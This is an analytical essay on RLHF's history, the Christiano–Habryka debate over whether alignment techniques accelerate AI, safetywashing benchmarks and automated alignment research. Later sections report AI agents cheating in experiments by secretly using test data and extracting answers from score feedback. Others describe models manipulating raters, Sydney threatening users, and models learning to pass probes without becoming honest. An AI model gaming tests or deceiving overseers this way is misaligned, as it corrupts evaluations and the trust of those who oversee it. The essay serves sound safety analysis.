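Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2. With only 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred the result to the original model's writing 86 percent of the time. Summarisation worked less well, and even after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters seem to have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

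OpenAI then improved the summaries until the method seemed ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research, and Ryan Lowe led the work on InstructGPT, the models Ouyang and colleagues described. In November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 trained with RLHF, and ChatGPT followed within days.

By 2026, human ratings are only one of several sources of reward. When a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a piece of code, developers can reward success directly. DeepSeek's R1 learned much of its reasoning this way, and its developers then used reward models to make it more helpful and less harmful. AI systems also do some of the rating, a possibility Christiano and his colleagues discussed early on. RLHF in the strict sense is still useful for tasks without a checkable answer, such as giving advice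 or refusing a dangerous request. But much of the reinforcement learning that now drives progress doesn't depend on human ratings, so the 2023 dispute is mainly about how soon AI became useful to ordinary people.

### Why Christiano defended the work

Christiano told TIME that RLHF "stands out as a very early and natural step" towards a plausible solution to alignment, but he never expected it to be the last step. Humans find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a capable system might behave well until it could act against people too quickly for anyone to stop it.

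Christiano's main defence in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was that researchers need basic methods before they can make progress on alignment problems. If nobody has built RLHF or seen a speculative problem, few people care that RLHF would fail to fix it. Building RLHF shows which of the predicted failures really occur, and it gives safety researchers practice in turning ideas into working systems, which Christiano thought they badly needed. Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work, but some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

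The copied summaries of 2019 support this part of the defence. They gave researchers a real case in which a model did well by exploiting a shortcut in human judgement, and the model was far too weak to do any harm.

Christiano also believed that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". Doing it early let researchers start on the next problem sooner. It also encouraged companies to adopt a clean, flexible method when they might otherwise have relied on a collection of crude fixes.

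His third argument was that avoiding RLHF would build up an overhang of unnoticed ability. Even without an overhang, he thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

Christiano admitted that the first argument had a weakness. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. The early start on RLHF therefore led to less progress on the harder problems than he had hoped. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on ideas that suited small models.

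### The charges against it

The most common criticism is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which attracted money and brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that other tricks could fix many obvious faults. He also argued that safety researchers should expect to cause only a small part of AI progress, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up.

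Critics also say that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid anything that looks bad to raters, so harmful behaviour that looks fine can survive, and developers may feel safer than they should. Christiano answered that researchers can still train and study models without RLHF. They can also let weak raters train a model and have stronger raters check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He thought it far too optimistic to expect visible faults to force companies to look for deep solutions, and argued that without RLHF they would have covered up the same faults in cruder ways.

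The reply is convincing about researchers, who can choose which models to study, but less so about customers and politicians, who see only the finished product. They may well think better of a polite chatbot than they would of the raw model underneath.

Some readers worried that RLHF also makes the model more dangerous. They argued that a model that only predicts text reflects the world its text came from, and that training it to please people distorts that reflection in ways nobody understands. Christiano pointed out that training a model to imitate human examples would distort it too. He accepted one form of the worry, that a model trained to get high ratings may get them by manipulating the raters.

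He also conceded that most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would disappear if training on human evaluations could never work for advanced AI. He did not think anyone had shown that it could never work. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that such training would produce deceptive models, but could not justify 90 percent confidence rather than 50 percent.

### Whether others would have done it

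Conjecture objected most strongly to the claim that someone else would have built RLHF anyway. Obvious opportunities are taken quickly only when many well-informed people compete for them. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure. An idea that seemed obvious to Christiano might therefore have gone undeveloped for years. Conjecture added that if every alignment researcher used the same excuse, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

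This last point can be correct even if each researcher's excuse is true. Suppose three safety-minded teams could each develop a technique, and no one else would do so for two years. If one team holds back, another finishes the work a month later. Each team then speeds up the field by no more than a month, but together they speed it up by two years. So it matters whether the "others" include people who don't share the worry about AI.

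Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pressed Christiano on this. He said Anthropic was the only other leading developer to have set up RLHF before ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would probably have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have pursued RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

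The research record partly supports Christiano. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues were also training a summariser in 2019 with a reward model based on human judgements. Several other teams had recently used human feedback to improve translation or conversation, so the idea was clearly available outside OpenAI. Most of those teams lacked a model as strong as GPT-3 and a commercial reason to spend heavily on the method, but both would have come with time. A delay of a year or two is therefore more plausible than a permanent gap, though nobody can say how long the delay would have lasted.

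Christiano has described his own contribution similarly. In the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he said that developing RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration", because he expected the method to appear eventually anyway.

### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

Habryka, the critic who compared ChatGPT to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, guessed that total investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion and could easily vary by half from year to year. He also guessed that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

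Christiano estimated that an increase of this size, 2 to 5 percent of all AI investment, would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, counting every effect.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, which made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. If one or two weeks is right for ordinary investment, that multiplier gives three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies enormously, which raises the average further. When analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached about 100 million monthly users in two months, he increased his estimate of its impact by half.

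These figures describe the effect of ChatGPT's release, only part of which was due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be four to eight weeks on his original estimate. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead trained the chatbot to imitate good conversations, which would mean that RLHF itself made almost no difference.

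In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, but outside the top ten.

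### What RLHF added to the models

The ideal test of how much RLHF contributes would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained with it. Christiano's evidence was the modest difference between two versions of GPT-3.5. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate human-written answers and high-scoring model outputs, while text-davinci-003 was trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found that the two performed about equally well on most language tasks and that the RLHF version did worse on two.

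GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after. Individual scores changed much more, but in both directions. For example, the score on the quantitative part of an American graduate admission test rose from 57.5 to 67.5 percent, while the score on a school mathematics test fell from 91.4 to 86.2 percent.

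These results are good evidence that RLHF adds little knowledge or reasoning ability, but weak evidence about profit, because customers also pay for a model that does what they ask. About 73 percent of the time, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to real customer requests over those of a model of the same size trained only by imitation. That is a larger gap than Christiano's "nearly as well" suggests.

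The comparison between the two versions of GPT-3.5 also understates what human feedback can do, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from highly rated answers, though without a reward model. This doesn't contradict Christiano, who claimed only that other methods could replace RLHF. But the alternative was closely related to RLHF, and OpenAI might not have thought of it so soon without the earlier work.

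One reader guessed that RLHF is only slightly better than imitation at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones. The experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) fit this guess well. The RLHF model scored 44 percent to the imitation model's 30 percent in comparisons of helpfulness, and 62 percent to 5 percent in comparisons of harmlessness. A large company that fears embarrassment may care more about the harmlessness result when it decides whether to release a chatbot.

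Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was a real-world test of how much RLHF mattered. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, came out in February 2023 and was soon insulting and threatening users. An online commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, and RLHF had made ChatGPT viable. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Sydney.

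Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. It repeated itself a lot, which even text-davinci-002 did not do. Unlike ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, Bing's chatbot used an early form of GPT-4 and could search the web, where some users deliberately put text for it to find. A Microsoft manager said the chatbot had run for a year in markets including India and Indonesia without complaints of this kind.

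Bing is weak evidence for either side. Microsoft kept the chatbot running and limited the length of conversations, the sort of crude fix that Christiano had said could do a lot. But Microsoft may also have changed the training.

### The estimates and the break-even rule

The earlier break-even rule turns these weeks into a gain or a loss. If the pass-through *p* is 0.5, an arrival date four weeks earlier, the top of Christiano's range, implies a speed-up of 4/0.5 = 8 weeks. The world loses eight early weeks and gets back four late ones. If a late week is worth 1.5 early weeks, the net effect is

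4 × 1.5 − 8 = −2 early weeks.

An arrival date 12 weeks earlier, the middle of Habryka's original range, implies a 24-week speed-up and a loss worth six early weeks.

| Value of a late week (*r*) | Arrival 4 weeks earlier | Arrival 12 weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 weeks | −12 weeks |
| 1.5 | −2 weeks | −6 weeks |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +4 weeks | +12 weeks |
| 10 | +32 weeks | +96 weeks |

Both columns change sign when *r* passes 2. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about the number of weeks, but that number affects only the size of the gain or loss. If *r* is above 2 and *p* is 0.5, Habryka's larger estimate makes ChatGPT look better than Christiano's does.

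On the podcast, Christiano said he thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, though much less so than speeding up AI in general. With *p* at 0.5, that fits an *r* somewhat below 2. But he also guessed that if AI slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel half to two thirds of the delay. If it cancelled two thirds, *p* would be one third and the break-even value of *r* would fall to 1.5. A small change in the guess about pass-through is therefore enough to change the estimated effect from mildly harmful to neutral.

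Habryka's main worry was that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race and that their spending would keep progress fast later on, which would raise *p*. If *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 1.5, an arrival date 12 weeks earlier is a net loss equivalent to 10.5 early weeks, and the speed-up helps only if *r* is above 5. If *p* is above 1, the speed-up does harm at any value of *r*, because the world loses late weeks as well as early ones.

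The rule measures only time, so the safety value of RLHF must be weighed against the loss. McAleese estimates that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022. If each early week of preparation is equivalent to a week of their work, losing two weeks means losing about 15 person-years, and losing six weeks means losing about 46. RLHF could plausibly have been worth that much to safety research, since several later methods build on it.

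However, only the benefit of having RLHF earlier counts in this comparison. If another team would have developed it a year later, safety researchers gained one year of using it, just as companies gained one year of selling it. Habryka remembered people defending their RLHF research by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. If they were right, both the safety benefit and the speed-up were larger.

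## How to weigh other alignment techniques that also speed up AI

Many alignment techniques have the same double effect as RLHF, because customers and safety researchers both want models that tell the truth and do what people ask. The dispute over RLHF suggests four questions to ask about any of them:

1. How much safety does the technique add on the systems that matter, meaning those close to being able to cause a catastrophe?
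2. How much does it speed up AI, by making models more capable or easier to sell?
3. How soon would others have found it?
4. Does it hide failures that people would otherwise have noticed?

Developing a technique first does little good or harm if others would soon have found it. Companies search hardest for ideas that make money, so someone will probably soon develop any technique with obvious commercial value. A technique that only safety researchers want could go undeveloped for years, so working on it makes more difference.

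A speed-up can be harmless or even helpful under the break-even rule, but this becomes less likely as the arrival date gets closer. A technique that makes a dangerous model look safe by hiding its failures does harm even if it doesn't speed up AI.

### Whether safety scores only follow ability

Developers usually measure a technique's safety benefit with standard tests. If scores on those tests rise whenever models become more capable, a company can present capability gains as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how many tests have this problem.

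Researchers combined chat models' results on twelve ability tests into a single score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings match, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
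|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral rules (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding social bias in ambiguous cases (BBQ) | −37% |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −46% |
| Not repeating users' opinions back to them (Sycophancy) | −67% |

For comparison, ability tests had an average correlation of 68 percent with one another. Tests of what a model knows therefore resembled ability tests, unlike tests of how it behaves. A high correlation suggests that developers will get much of the tested property anyway by building more capable models, though the property may still be important. A test with a low correlation isn't necessarily a good test.

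*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, partly confirms this. Models' safety on this test correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and also among the most inclined to act dangerously, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less inclined to do so.

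*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. Models with higher scores were better at completing retail tasks (correlation 0.60). Among 21 models, those with higher scores were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). This second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added 19 more models, and it was close to zero among the new models alone. The samples are too small to say whether the change is real.

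So the evidence still suggests that more capable models don't automatically behave more safely, but it no longer gives much reason to think that they generally behave worse. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on which company had made them. This fits the idea that developers' choices matter, though the comparison can't show which ones.

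The way researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what they test. R-Judge, one of the tests in the same study, measures whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets a score of

2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

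None of these correlations can show whether a particular alignment technique makes models more capable. To find that out, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the technique.

### Training on AI feedback and written principles

Developers can replace RLHF's human raters with an AI system that follows a list of written principles. Anthropic called an early version of this method "constitutional AI". The model criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, then learned from an AI's judgements about which answers followed them better.

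Written principles let outsiders see what the developers are aiming for, and AI judges can cover far more situations than paid contractors. But cheap feedback makes products easier to build, and an AI judge can pass its blind spots on to the model trained on its feedback.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and let AI agents design the training. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

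In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released version on the ten faults. Published training recipes for open models use a hundred to a thousand times as much data.

This is good evidence that AI-designed training can correct known faults cheaply, but weaker evidence about its effect on AI progress. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but had no reason to reject one that raised them. They also did not measure how much more customers would pay for the corrected models. Since companies already use AI to produce training data, one more published method probably speeds them up only slightly.

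The risk of hiding failures is more serious. When the agents worked towards a single test, their methods did not generalise to other tests. A company that trains on a narrow set of tests could therefore score very well without making its model much safer, and no set of tests covers faults that nobody has thought of.

### Helping people judge answers they cannot check

Debate and recursive reward modelling are scalable oversight techniques, meant to help people supervise AI that knows more than they do. Their potential safety benefit is large, because human ratings become unreliable when raters can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. But developers who can reliably judge difficult work can also train models to do more of it.

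Ren and colleagues criticised the field for this overlap. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets that researchers use in oversight experiments, had correlations of 78 and 89 percent with general ability. They concluded that many oversight methods were ordinary ways to get better answers, relabelled as oversight. That conclusion goes too far, because the correlations show only that these tests can't separate safety from ability. An oversight method could still help people catch a lie.

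In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested a small-scale version of the problem. A weak model, standing in for a human supervisor, labelled examples for a stronger model to learn from. The researchers measured success as

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the student achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the best possible score is 80 and the student reaches 75, the result is 0.75.

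Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough. So far, the method has shown neither a safety benefit nor a speed-up on a commercial model.

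### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Their work could expose deceptive alignment, which tests of a model's answers might miss. It is more likely to reveal failures than to hide them, unlike training a model to look good.

Interpretability research can speed up AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits close study of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant parts of a text, with "numerous fundamental improvements". But much of that study was informal, quite unlike the structured analysis typical of the field. In late 2022, some safety researchers were alarmed that H3, a new kind of language model, drew on interpretability work. H3 did not replace the transformer, and most attempts to do better than simply making models larger have achieved little.

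Interpretability could also bring in revenue without making any model more capable. Amodei points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, so opaque models can't be used for them. He adds that interpretability could help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins.

One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found uses interpretability in training. It relies on a probe, a simple program that searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes true answers from false ones. The method gave more weight to the weak teacher's labels when they matched the probe's output. It recovered 0.93 of the gap, but it also used several other techniques, so nobody knows how much the probe contributed.

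Rewarding a model for passing a probe can also hide failures, because the model may learn to pass without becoming honest. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some probes out of training and using them only as checks.

### Using AI to do alignment research

Anthropic argues that automated alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. If AI agents can do this research, more of it gets done each month before dangerous AI arrives. But agents that can run safety experiments can also run experiments that make AI more capable, which shortens the time left.

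Suppose 18 months remain, and AI researchers triple the speed of safety work whose results are easy to measure but halve the time left. That work gets the equivalent of 27 months instead of 18. Work that AI can't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty or deciding whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough, gets only nine months. If people need both kinds, they could end up less prepared despite doing more research.

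In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this imbalance is likely. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, measure the result and try again, but alignment researchers can't release a potentially dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster. They have to judge what safer experiments imply about it, often with no clear way to check that judgement.

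Some researchers hope to advance alignment without speeding up AI by improving AI's philosophical reasoning, which alignment needs, rather than its coding and mathematics, which companies already work hard on. Others doubt that anyone can improve philosophical reasoning without improving those skills too. Reasoning well about questions whose answers are hard to check might also help an AI invent better AI designs. There is little direct evidence for either view.

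The gains already look real for easily measured work. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best agent method came from roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of cheap trial and error than for the agents' research judgement.

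Some agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including some where agents secretly used test data, and excluded those runs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the kinds of cheating they saw.

Cheating is easier to catch when a task has a right answer. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about honest mistakes in work that people can't check. Training for human approval, as in RLHF, leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots. If ten checks each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰) when the checks are independent, but still 30 percent when they all share the same blind spot.

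*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues for leaving some alignment problems unsolved. According to the essay, the first AI systems that do research may cheat so clumsily that companies catch them and consider them useless. Fixing the cheating would then speed up AI progress and give society less time to prepare. The argument depends on the cheating staying clumsy, and companies have a strong reason to fix it whatever safety researchers do.

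The essay recommends building tests of honesty and other aspects of alignment, which AI researchers could later use as targets. This would probably speed up current progress less than a new training method would. Wen and colleagues also think designing good measures is becoming the main bottleneck. Such tests would have to be very hard to game, though, and the agents in Wen and colleagues' work gamed even tests that the researchers had tried to protect.

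### Publishing, keeping results private or choosing other work

Publishing a technique gives it to every AI developer as well as to other safety researchers. Keeping it secret avoids that, but errors are then harder to find and safety teams elsewhere have to repeat the work. One compromise is to share results among people at several organisations who promise not to use them to make AI more capable. This requires trust and better security than the leading companies have.

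The case for publishing is strongest for a way to detect deception that does little to improve a model. A general method for making models learn faster is a better candidate for secrecy, even if its inventor wants to use it for safety. Chen et al. and Wen et al. released their code, which lets others check the results but also helps anyone who wants to automate research.

Publishing a technique is also a separate decision from launching a product with it. Anthropic trained a chatbot similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for research without seeking publicity.

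Researchers can also choose narrower goals, such as honesty instead of truthfulness. Making a model more truthful usually means making it more knowledgeable, whereas an honest model only has to report what it already believes. Ren and colleagues found a similar distinction in tests of confidence. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One measure of calibration had a 20 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, which also rewards correct answers, had a 96 percent correlation. Targeting the first measure is therefore more likely to improve safety without just making the model better at everything.

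Avoiding all commercially useful work would mean giving up on many of the problems that safety researchers most want to solve, because businesses also dislike false statements and unreliable behaviour. A project with ten units of safety benefit and one unit of speed-up is better than a project with one unit of safety benefit and no speed-up, unless a unit of speed-up does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety benefit does good.

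### Whether the effects are too uncertain to guide choices

Nobody can reliably predict how much a technique will speed up AI, and people tend to conclude that their own work is beneficial. Some researchers therefore think it is better to choose the most useful safety project and ignore the side effects. A rough calculation supports them:

harm as a share of safety benefit = A × B × C.

*A* is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, and *B* is how much their work speeds up AI compared with how much it would if they worked on speeding it up directly. *C* is the harm of bringing AI forward by a month divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. If *A* and *B* are both 10 percent and *C* is 10, the harm is 10 percent of the benefit. If *A* is only 1 percent, the harm is 1 percent of the benefit.

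The conclusion depends heavily on *B*, which nobody has measured. If safety work speeds up AI as much as direct work does, the harm in the first example equals the entire benefit. A few projects can also be very harmful even when the average harm is small. If one project in a hundred causes all the speed-up, and the harm is 10 percent of the benefit overall, that project does ten times as much harm as an average project does good. Researchers on the other 99 projects can ignore the problem, but they may not know in advance which project is the harmful one.

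Ignoring a technique's effect on AI progress amounts to assuming the effect is zero, which is also a guess. Conjecture argues that work that advances AI should meet a higher standard of justification, because companies have strong incentives to support it and few alignment researchers have time to argue against it. Before starting a project, a researcher can write down who would use the results and which findings to keep private, then ask someone with no stake in the project to check the reasoning. If two projects offer similar safety benefits, even a rough estimate of their commercial use is enough to favour the one with less.
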